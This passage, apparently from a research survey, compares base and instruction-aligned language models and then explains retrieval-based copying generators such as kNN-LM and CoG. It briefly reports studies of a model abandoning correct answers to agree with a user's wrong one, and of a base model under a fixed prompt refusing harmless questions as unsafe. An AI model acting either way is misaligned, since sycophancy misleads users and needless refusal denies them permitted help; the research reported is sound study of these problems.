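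Ordinary instruction data has a much smaller effect on such tests. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned two base models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 123,000 general instructions and replies. They tested them on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. No score changed by more than about two points, and neither MMLU score changed at all. They then tuned the models again on garbled instructions, for example with a quarter of the words deleted or shuffled, and the scores were just as good.

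That seems to contradict FLAN, where removing the instructions considerably hurt performance. But Alajrami and colleagues gave their models five worked examples with each MMLU question, so the models could tell what to do without any practice in reading instructions. FLAN's models received only the instruction. Tests that supply examples measure what a model knows and can work out, but they are a poor measure of whether it follows instructions.

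The later training stages matter more for some skills than for others. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an earlier open training pipeline, reports that reinforcement learning after DPO improved its 8-billion-parameter model on two mathematics tests and on IFEval. The developers scored the model every 100 training steps and kept the version that did best overall on IFEval and one of the mathematics tests, so this selection may account for some of the gain. *Olmo 3* also reports that its Think models improved at every stage.

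There is less evidence that alignment improves factual recall. Han and colleagues' survey of instruction tuning cites experiments from 2024 in which tuning did not add knowledge and may have degraded it. The scores in *Olmo 3* are consistent with this. Its 32-billion-parameter Think model scores 96.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 49.2% for the previous generation's aligned model of the same size. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model scores 30.9% and the older one 37.2%. However, the two generations have different base models, so we can't confidently attribute the drop to alignment.

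### Reliability, familiar tests and automatic judges

The second row of the table shows that the base model found the right answer to nearly every GSM8K problem at least once in 16 attempts, just as the aligned models did. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the ability but lacked reliability. This may overstate what the base model can do, since a lucky guess or faulty reasoning can sometimes produce the right number, but probably not by much on problems whose answers are open-ended numbers.

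Taking the most common of the 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points to about 80%, which Instruct reaches with a single answer. For someone who wants one answer to one question, reliability is most of what makes a model useful, and alignment provides it without generating 16 answers. Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't work for a letter or a summary.

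Aligned models' scores may be inflated by test material in their alignment data. Karouzos and colleagues searched for identical runs of 13 tokens in Olmo 3's alignment data and their tests. For six of the 15 tests, including IFEval and WildBench, the overlap was between 7% and 30%. GSM8K was not among the six, so copied questions are unlikely to explain the jump in mathematics. Results on the affected tests also followed the same pattern as results on the unaffected ones.

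A model can also get good at a familiar kind of instruction without getting equally good at others. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scores 93.8% on IFEval but 68.1% on IFBench, a newer test with different constraints. Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, scores 86.5% and 37.3%. IFBench may be harder, but the gaps between models change too much between the two tests for difficulty alone to explain the lower scores. Olmo 3.1 leads Qwen 3 by seven points on IFEval and 31 on IFBench. Qwen 3 leads Google's Gemma 3 27B by about one point on IFEval and six on IFBench, and it leads the older OLMo 2 32B by less than a point on both. A high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow other kinds of instructions.

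Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the summaries and WildBench responses. Instruct was trained partly on replies written by GPT models, including GPT-4.1, and on preference pairs judged by a GPT model, so some of its advantage may come from sharing the judge's style. This is less of a concern for Think, which had other teachers during instruction tuning and did about as well as Instruct on summaries. The researchers treat these ratings as supplementary, and the gaps are wide enough that the direction of the result is hardly in doubt.

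### What gets worse

Ouyang and colleagues noticed early on that, after reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension, HellaSwag and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer unaligned models.

Mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning kept the model training on the kind of text it had started from. This reduced the drops in score on every affected test without making raters like the replies less. The model now beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well, because it lowered the reward without fully restoring the scores.

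Aligned models can also be harder to use for continuing a text, which is what base models are trained to do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of a human text and wanted them to continue in the same style. The base models did so, but the aligned models tended to answer questions in the passage, summarise it or rate it until the researchers added an instruction to continue. Such an instruction is easy to add when the user knows what to ask for.

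The narrowing of replies is harder to undo with a prompt, and it weakens methods that draw many answers and pick among them. On GSM8K, voting helped the base Olmo 3 a lot but added only 0.4 points for Think, which had less room to improve and whose correct answers were nearly identical. In programming, Think beat Instruct with one attempt each, but Instruct was ahead with 16. When a model's usual answer is a popular misconception, asking again mostly produces the same answer.

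Some tasks require varied answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base models weren't perfectly random, but the aligned ones were roughly ten times further from an even spread and strongly favoured 7, as people do.

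The models then played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and always searched the most likely spot. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and a player who hid at random would get about 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51. Each training stage lowered the score, to 6 after instruction tuning with the Tülu 3 method, −30 after DPO, and −34 after the full method. All the models came from one base model, so the size of the effect may differ for other base models.

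These failures don't matter equally. Anyone who needs random numbers can get them from a line of code, as West and Potts acknowledge, and an aligned model with access to tools can run that line itself. They also suggest that being worse at bluffing games might be good for safety, since such strategies are used mostly in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. But if an agent negotiates for its user, an opponent could exploit its predictability.

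Findings on creative writing appear to conflict. West and Potts ran four small contests among four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two aligned versions, on topics such as coffee and sleep. Raters found a base-model poem the most original in every contest. But the base model never won for pleasantness and won only once when raters chose the poem they preferred. Its typical poem ranked near the bottom on preference. In story-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini, aligned versions of Olmo 3 beat their base model nearly every time.

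Both results make sense if overall preference and originality are different things. In the poetry contests, preference had a modest positive correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). Training on preferences should therefore produce writing that most readers like and few find surprising. The aligned model is the better choice for someone who wants a decent story on the first attempt, but a writer looking for one striking line among 20 attempts might still do better with the base model.

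Karouzos and colleagues recommend that developers try to keep more of the variety by drawing training replies from many different models. The broader mix used for Instruct restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost in instruction tuning, but DPO then removed much of it again. Broader data may therefore only delay the loss, and they think preventing it will probably require changing the training objective. Turning off Think's reasoning at the time of use did not bring the variety back.

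## Can a base model be useful without instruction tuning?

A base model can do useful work when given a good prompt, as FLAN's base model did with a few examples and GPT-3 did with carefully written instructions. So alignment is not a precondition for usefulness, if "precondition" means that a model is useless without it. It is harder to say how much of an aligned model's usefulness people can get without tuning, and what they have to supply instead.

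### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during next-token training, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They collected 1,000 prompts with replies, partly from question-and-answer forums and partly written by hand. The prompts varied, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant.

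The resulting model did well when people compared its replies with those of other models. Zhou and colleagues report that its replies were as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. These percentages include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's replies in the other 57% of cases.

The careful selection may not have mattered much. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the longest replies from standard datasets. Two language models acting as judges consistently rated these models above ones tuned on carefully selected sets. Such judges tend to favour long answers, which may explain part of the result.

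LIMA is still an instruction-tuned model, so it shows that a little tuning can have a large effect, but not that a model needs none. The experiment also supports the hypothesis only indirectly, since a model might learn more than a new format from 1,000 examples.

### Where tuned and untuned models disagree

A more direct test compares base and aligned models token by token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave the base model a question and the aligned model's reply up to each position, then checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model would choose next. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first. The differences were mostly in style, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and they mattered more near the start of a reply.

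Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *Nudging* that a base model is usually uncertain where its token choices differ from an aligned model's. They counted a position as related to alignment if the aligned model's choice was not among the base model's top three. The base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, compared with only 11% of all positions.

In these comparisons, the base model always continues from words that the aligned model has already written, so the results don't show that it can write nine tenths of a good reply by itself. Without those words, it might follow the request to explain the moon landing with a second request and never reach the positions where the two models' predictions match. The 11% of tokens where they differ amounts to 22 tokens in a 200-token reply, and one early token can decide whether the text becomes a reply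 at all.

Still, the result suggests that people could try giving a base model the right context without training it further, since it may then behave much like an aligned one.

### Example dialogues in the prompt

Lin and colleagues got useful answers from base models without instruction tuning by using URIAL, a fixed prompt that contains general instructions and as few as three example questions with answers in an assistant's style. The user's question comes after the examples. The most likely continuation is another answer in the same style, so a base model will tend to write one. Lin and colleagues report that URIAL even outperforms instruction tuning and RLHF when the base model is strong.

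*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) retrieved examples for each question from a collection of instructions with replies. About nine of these were placed before the question in the prompt to an untuned Llama 2 model. With the examples, the model won about seven times as many comparisons against an OpenAI model as it did with the question alone, and became comparable to models with alignment tuning. Because retrieval takes the place of tuning here, a developer could change how the model replies by editing the collection. However, the examples take up space in the prompt on every request.

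Prompting a base model with examples also works for harder questions, but the result depends on how the developer samples from the model. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) gave Llama 3 models science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt. With settings that favour likely tokens, the 70-billion-parameter base model answered 78.0% correctly and its aligned version 78.5%. When they sampled from the full distribution instead, the base model fell to 63.5% and the aligned one only to 75.9%. An expert who chooses the examples and settings may therefore lose almost no accuracy by using the base model, but someone who doesn't know about either will lose a lot.

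### Tuning on replies alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis in another way in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, by training base models on replies without the instructions. These models still followed instructions, although less well than models with ordinary tuning. Since the training never showed them which request a reply belonged to, the link between the two must have come largely from next-token training. This fits the finding by Alajrami and colleagues that garbled instructions do little harm in tuning.

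Hewitt and colleagues also tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems, and the models could then write recipes on request. They then combined an untuned model with a few handwritten rules that gradually raised the probability of ending the text, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. The combination also followed instructions, which suggests that part of what a base model lacks is simply a tendency to end its response.

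### A few words from an aligned model

Fei and colleagues use a small aligned model to help a large base model generate text, a method they call nudging. The base model generates text until the probability of its most likely next token drops below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. The aligned model also determines when the reply ends.

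In one example problem, a girl eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than her, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama 2 70B alone answered 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and then began repeating the question. With nudging, the reply opened with "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct total of 6. In most tests the small model wrote about 10% of the words, largely formatting and transition words, while the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. The same division of work might suit a generator that writes style words as single tokens and copies content as phrases.

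The table gives average scores, in per cent, on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. Only the URIAL prompt contained examples.

| Method | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2 27B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, instruction only | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 46.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Small aligned model alone | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Base model nudged by the small model | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
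| Aligned version of the large model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

The nudged models did about as well as the large aligned ones. Fei and colleagues picked the best threshold for each model family, which slightly overstates the method's performance, but results were similar for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5. On a puzzle where the model must give the last letters of several words, the Gemma base model scored 6.7% and the small aligned model 4.7%. Together they scored 86.0%, so the base model evidently had an ability it rarely used on its own. Results also improved considerably with a larger base model, but hardly at all with a larger nudging model.

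URIAL did better against other methods on everyday requests than on the specialised tests in the table. GPT-4o rated its answers to everyday requests on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it 4.39 with Llama 2 and 4.45 with Gemma 2, slightly above nudging in both cases. On the specialised tests, URIAL trailed the aligned models, and OLMo did worse with the prompt than without it. The prompt led OLMo to refuse harmless questions as unsafe. A fixed prompt that suits one model may therefore fail on another.

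Yang and colleagues repeated the nudging experiment with Llama 3, using the 8-billion-parameter aligned model to nudge the 70-billion-parameter base model. They wanted to know how a few words could have such a large effect, so they measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. Alignment typically makes the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller, and at the start of a reply it can fall from 12 to 1.2. Nudging also lowered the base model's branching factor, and most of the nudges came early. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment steers a model towards low-entropy paths that already exist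 in the base model.

But making a base model as predictable as an aligned one evidently doesn't make it as capable. A low branching factor doesn't mean that a reply is good, since a model stuck repeating one sentence would also have one. Fei and colleagues had tested the same pair of Llama 3 models for accuracy, and nudging worked much less well there. On GSM8K, the nudged model scored 68.5%, compared with 73.3% for the small aligned model alone and 82.8% for the large aligned model.

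Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to how Meta trained Llama 3, which used the stages after next-token training to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning. For models trained this way, alignment affects more than format. On another mathematics test, the small aligned model scored 51.9% without examples, while the large base model scored 41.4% with them.

Nudging still requires alignment, since someone has to tune the small model, but it shows that a large base model can be useful without any change to its own weights. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) instead combines models to balance quality and variety. It switches from token to token between an aligned model, which provides quality, and its base version, which provides variety, and achieves a better balance than either model does alone.

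### Where a gap remains

The strongest challenge to URIAL came from *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), which compared it with ordinary instruction tuning on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations. URIAL did worse, especially with more capable base models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does better than tuning when the base model is strong. Adding more and better-chosen examples narrowed the gap without closing it. When only a few examples were available for either method, putting them in the prompt was a reasonable alternative to tuning on them.

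Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, questioned the idea that a few examples are enough. They reasoned that if a base model already has an ability, its performance should stop improving after a small amount of tuning. On many tasks, performance kept improving as they added data. This is good evidence against the view that 1,000 examples bring out everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence that the later examples teach new abilities, because a model might need many examples to use an existing ability reliably.

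Reasoning models give another reason for doubt. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the token comparison to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, using much smaller models from the same family, without that training, to predict its next tokens. Disagreement fell to about 20% of positions and then rose to around 30%, whereas between an ordinary aligned model and its base model it declines early in the reply and stays low.

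Size is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because a small model trained on similar reasoning data agreed with the large one much more closely. The models do differ greatly in size, though, which could account for some of the disagreement.

Many of the disagreements were again over words that look like style, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", but in a reasoning model "wait" can start a check that finds an error. The disagreements were concentrated at the beginning of sentences, where about 40% of tokens differed, and the rate fell to about 15% within a few tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. A few words at the start of a reply may be enough to make a base model sound like an assistant, but a long argument seems to need guidance in sentence after sentence.

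### Measuring how much tuning adds

Part of this dispute comes from vague terms. Nobody had defined what it means for a model to "already have" an ability, so both sides could read the same results in their own favour. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the term with a number. They ask how long a computer program has to be to make a given model reach a given score on a task:

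C(T at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to the model θ

The program can use the model's weights, which don't count toward its length. Without a language model, any program that solves school mathematics problems written in ordinary English would presumably be very long. If a short program can solve them with the model, most of the necessary information must already be in the weights. The hypothesis is that many difficult tasks can be solved by short programs with access to a base model.

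No method can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built working programs and measured their lengths. Some contained a compressed prompt with examples, some contained compressed training examples and tuned the model on them before answering, and others stored a small set of extra weights. The shortest program can't be longer than any program that works, so each measurement gives an upper limit on its length.

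The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. One of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the code needed to run the model at all. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

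Following exact instructions took more data. The models needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores on IFEval, which is far more than three example dialogues but still tiny next to the terabytes of text used in next-token training. IFEval scores also need careful reading. Even a model that started from random weights reached 26.6%, presumably because nonsense can meet requirements such as avoiding commas.

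Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared base models with their final aligned versions. Next-token training made good scores possible, and the later training allowed very short programs to reach them. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 3 megabytes for IFEval. For the aligned models, making the program longer than about one kilobyte made almost no difference to the scores.

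The later training also raised the best achievable score. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Some of this gain could come from familiarity with the tests, because the later stages of both models' training included data for them.

This approach is compatible with both sides of the dispute. A short program can bring a base model to a good score, while a top score still takes much more information, which is consistent with what Raghavendra and colleagues observed. However, the measure includes only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. The researchers searched over many settings, with up to 395,000 training examples for mathematics. A prompt of a few hundred bytes may be enough to make a base model useful, but that doesn't help a user who doesn't know what to write in it.

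### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether tuning creates new mechanisms or adjusts existing ones. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly but changes its answer after the user states a wrong one. They examined attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from one part of the text to another.

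The heads responsible were identified by running the same question with and without the user's opinion. In the run with the opinion, the output of a single head was replaced with its output from the other run, and the effect was measured by how far the model moved back to its original answer. Two groups stood out, heads in the earlier layers that carried the user's opinion and heads in the later layers that retrieved the answer.

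Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base and tuned versions shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer heads. The average effect of the answer heads barely changed with tuning, from 0.117 to 0.118 (1 would mean that replacing the head fully restored the original answer), while that of the opinion heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. So tuning left the retrieval of answers nearly unchanged and made the model more responsive to what the user had said.

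This matches the superficial alignment hypothesis in one respect, since the mechanism was mostly present in the base model. It also shows that amplifying an existing mechanism can matter a great deal to users, in this case for the worse. The comparison covers one narrow behaviour in one pair of models. The base model has no notion of a user, so the researchers stated the wrong answer as a plain fact in the text, and agreeing with a document is not quite the same as deferring to a person. They used the same wording for the tuned model to keep the comparison fair.

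### Base models that have already seen instructions

All these comparisons assume that the base model hasn't been trained on instruction data, which is doubtful for recent models such as *K2-Horizon*. Even when developers don't deliberately add instruction data to next-token training, web text contains forum questions with answers and, increasingly, conversations with chatbots. When a recent base model answers well after three examples, this may be partly due to instruction data in its training text that wasn't labeled as such.

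Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this problem in most of their experiments by using models from the end of the first stage of next-token training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this leaves out 150 billion tokens of later, more specialised text, but not any instructions and replies that were already in the web pages.

The basic finding doesn't depend on recent models, however. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and FLAN's base model from 2021, before chatbot conversations were common on the web, and both did useful work with examples in their prompts. Instruction data in next-token training is a bigger problem for claims about how little help a base model needs. If a 2026 model needs only a few hundred bytes of help, that may be due as much to its training text as to the nature of alignment.

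### The reading of "precondition" that survives

A base model can be useful without instruction tuning, and for everyday requests a good prompt can bring it close to an aligned model. But in every successful case, the information about how to reply came from examples a person wrote, a collection of good replies, or a small model that was already tuned. These substitutes are less dependable for conversations over several turns, exact constraints and long reasoning. They fall furthest behind aligned models when developers use the later training stages to teach skills as well as a style of reply.

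How useful a base model is without instruction tuning therefore depends on who uses it and for what. If a model is meant to handle many kinds of task for anyone who simply states a request, it needs guidance on how to reply that the user doesn't have to provide. Instruction alignment is the most reliable known way to build in that guidance, so it is close to a practical precondition for the "universally useful" models that Cao and colleagues had in mind.

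## How does a model write by copying retrieved text?

Systems that copy retrieved text differ mainly in how much they copy at once. kNN-LM copies single words, while later designs can copy whole phrases.

### Copying the next word with kNN-LM

An English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to much the same next words, even without knowing any of his books. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, suspected that language models are also better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what follows them, and built kNN-LM to exploit this.

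Their datastore covered 103 million words of Wikipedia, and each stored vector was a list of 1,024 numbers from inside the model's last layer. During writing, the system computes the same kind of vector for the current text x, written f(x), and finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to it. To save time, the search software groups the stored vectors into 4,096 clusters and looks only in the 32 nearest ones. The neighbours then give each word y a probability:

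p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))) over neighbours followed by y, divided by the same sum over all neighbours

Here kᵢ is a stored vector and d is the squared distance, so close neighbours count for much more than distant ones. The final prediction weights these probabilities by λ and the model's own by 1 − λ.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is "Dickens is the author of" and the search returns four neighbours. Two led to "Oliver", at distances 1 and 2, one led to "Great", at distance 2, and one led to "a", at distance 3. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.688. "Oliver" therefore gets 0.503 / 0.688, or 73%. With λ at 0.25, the mixture is as follows:

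| Next word | Datastore | Model alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oliver" | 73% | 10% | 26% |
| "Great" | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| "a" | 7% | 30% | 24% |
| All other words | 0% | 55% | 41% |

"Oliver" replaces "a" as the most likely word. Every word that the search did not return loses a quarter of its probability, even if it fits well.

In the original tests, a model with 247 million parameters had a perplexity of 18.65 on Wikipedia text. A datastore made from its own training text lowered this to 16.12. Searching could also replace some training. A model trained on 100 million tokens and allowed to search 3 billion reached 13.73, while one trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17 without searching. For a Wikipedia model tested on books, a datastore of books reduced perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, although a model trained on books reached 11.89. The best value of λ, the weight given to the stored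 text, was 0.25 on familiar text but 0.65 when the datastore had to supply an unfamiliar kind of text, which gave the stored text more influence on the next word than the model had.

It is less clear why the method works. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the cases where the datastore helped most were mainly rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-copies of training sentences. But much of the gain doesn't need a datastore. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced it with a second output table of ordinary size, trained to predict words from the vector that kNN-LM uses for searching. The model normally predicts from a different vector, so mixing the two predictions combines two representations of the same text. This lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, just over half of the improvement they got with kNN-LM, which reached 19.10.

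*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) also contradicts the idea that the method is best at rare words. In its tests, kNN-LM predicted rare tokens worse than the model alone under every setting, and it helped with frequent ones instead. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) did find a benefit for rare words, but in grammar tests, where a model should give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. On relative clauses with rare words, retrieval raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 41% to 70%. Most of the improvement came from stored sentences with the same grammatical structure. Both findings could be right if stored examples help a model handle the grammar around a rare word but don't help it predict the word itself.

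### Lower perplexity without better text

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found that adding a datastore did not clearly improve a model's writing, even though it lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, which should be a good sign. They used a small GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and a datastore with about as many entries, and had the model continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages with and without the datastore.

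The datastore raised MAUVE from 0.773 to 0.793 with one common sampling method and lowered it from 0.807 to 0.793 with another. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of texts. They preferred the plain model's text 51% of the time and kNN-LM's 49%, and they found 37% of the choices difficult. Training the model and its retrieval component jointly didn't solve the problem either. TRIME, which was trained this way, scored 0.889 without its external datastore and 0.885 with it.

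Wang and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the datastore raised the probability of the correct next token at only 42% of positions and lowered it at the other 58%. Perplexity can still improve because it depends on the average log probability. With λ at 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability, which lowers its log probability by 0.29. A token that rises from 1% to 20% gains 3.0, enough to offset the largest possible loss on ten others. But when the model writes a long text, many slightly worse token choices may cancel out the few large gains.

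The other proposed cause is that the search becomes less reliable as the model writes. In a perplexity test, the system always searches with text a person wrote. During generation, it increasingly searches with the model's own text, which may resemble nothing in the datastore. The researchers found that as the text grew longer, the retrieved probabilities spread over more words, and did so faster than the model's own probabilities. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. They had also chosen λ for low perplexity, and they suggest that using the datastore only when its prediction is confident might work better.

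### Better recall without better reasoning

Some researchers hoped that a good datastore could make up for limited training data. *SILO Language Models* describes 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on public-domain and permissively licensed text, with copyrighted material kept in a datastore from which its owners could remove it. On average across 14 kinds of text, the datastore closed 90% of the perplexity gap with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on less restricted data.

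In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) asked whether gains like this make a model better at tasks. They added kNN datastores to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One datastore held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The results depended heavily on how well the datastore matched the task. Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.63 to 9.74 with the general datastore and rose to 11.33 with the textbooks.

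The researchers expected retrieval to help on tasks that mostly require matching patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and it helped slightly. With the general datastore, Llama 2 improved on five of nine such datasets and got worse on three. In one case, retrieving from the textbooks corrected a judgement of sentiment only because some irrelevant passages happened to sound positive.

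Retrieval usually lowered scores on reasoning tasks. Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.83% to 12.05% with the general datastore and to 13.48% with the textbooks. Llama 3's score also fell with both, while Mistral's rose by a fraction of a point. A datastore containing Wikipedia text gave almost no benefit, even on questions written from Wikipedia articles.

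Failure to find the right entries explains only part of this. Geng and colleagues also tried putting the test questions and answers into the datastore, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. The score on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 55.8 to 95.6. Scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which call for written answers, roughly doubled but reached only 46.4 and 49.9.

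The errors suggest that the search matches the wording of a passage better than the meaning of a question. A model that correctly named Tesco as Britain's largest supermarket chain switched to Asda because a retrieved passage had the words "supermarket giant" just before that name. When asked to count 11 musical instruments, a model with retrieval answered 10, which had followed similar wording in unrelated problems. HotpotQA questions often require facts from two articles, and the search tended to return names that fitted only one of them. When the researchers tuned λ directly on examples from two of the tasks, the best value was close to zero.

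### Copying phrases from retrieved documents

kNN-LM searches its whole datastore for every word, which makes it slow. Lan, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Is All You Need*, let a model copy several words in one step. Their system, CoG, treats any run of words in a document as a phrase it can copy, and treats the same words in two documents as different phrases because their contexts differ.

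CoG first uses a separate search tool to find 1,024 documents related to the text it has to continue. These contain about 950,000 phrases on average. A phrase encoder, a network that reads each document in both directions, produces a "start" and an "end" vector for every token. The vector for a phrase joins the start vector of its first token to the end vector of its last. This saves storage because a passage of 256 tokens contains 32,896 possible phrases but needs only 512 vectors.

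A second network, the prefix encoder, turns the text so far into a vector. CoG takes the dot product of this vector with the vector of every phrase and every ordinary token, then ranks phrases and tokens together and picks from that ranking. After "The Dune film was released", it copied "in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States" from a document, and later wrote "Before", "that" and a comma as single tokens. When CoG generated text by sampling, 43% of the pieces were one word long, 22% were two words and 18% were three.

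To train such a model, developers need to cut documents into phrases. Lan and colleagues worked from left to right, each time cutting off the longest piece that also appeared in another document. They started from GPT-2 and compared CoG with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text. CoG scored 26.14 on MAUVE and GPT-2 scored 23.43. People preferred CoG's text in 48% of comparisons and GPT-2's in 28%. CoG was about as fast as GPT-2, while kNN-LM took seven times as long. However, CoG had twice as many parameters as GPT-2 because of its phrase encoder.

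When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia collection with legal documents, CoG, with no extra training, beat a GPT-2 trained further on those documents. But CoG can only copy from the documents that the first search finds, so a poor search leaves it with poor phrases.

### Searching a single table of phrases

Cao and colleagues removed the document search. Their model looks for the next phrase in one table of 137 million phrases taken from 29 million short blocks of Wikipedia text. The table also contains GPT-2's tokens, so the model can still write text when no phrase is available for it.

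The prefix encoder starts out as GPT-2. The phrase encoder comes from DensePhrases, an earlier system for finding answers to questions in text. The researchers train only the prefix encoder. Because the phrase encoder stays frozen, they can compute its 137 million vectors just once.

At each step, the system retrieves the 128 candidates whose vectors have the highest dot products with the prefix vector and turns these products into probabilities. It discards phrases with a probability below 0.4, samples from the remaining candidates and adds the result to the text. Before the next step, it splits any copied phrase into tokens, so the prefix encoder always reads an ordinary token sequence.

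### Why one sentence has many generation paths

Even a sentence as short as "The Moon rises" has several generation paths. Treating each word as one token, and supposing that the table contains every phrase in the sentence, there are four. With invented probabilities for each step, they are:

| Generation path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The → Moon → rises | 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0001 |
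| The Moon → rises | 0.004 × 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| The → Moon rises | 0.10 × 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| The Moon rises | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| All paths | | 0.0010 |

Counting only the single-token path would underestimate the sentence's probability by a factor of ten. Each gap between tokens may or may not be a boundary, so n tokens can be split in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is more than 500,000 for 20 tokens. The same phrase can also come from many documents, which further increases the number of paths.

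The system can compute the total from left to right without listing every path. The prefix encoder reads the same tokens however the model produced them, so the probability of "rises" after "The Moon" is the same on every path. "The" has a probability of 0.10. "The Moon" has 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.004 = 0.006. The full sentence has 0.006 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.003 + 0.0004 = 0.0010. This technique, called dynamic programming, takes a number of steps proportional to n². Cao and colleagues call the result an approximation because the system gives a probability only to the candidates it retrieves at each step.

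### Choosing which path to train on

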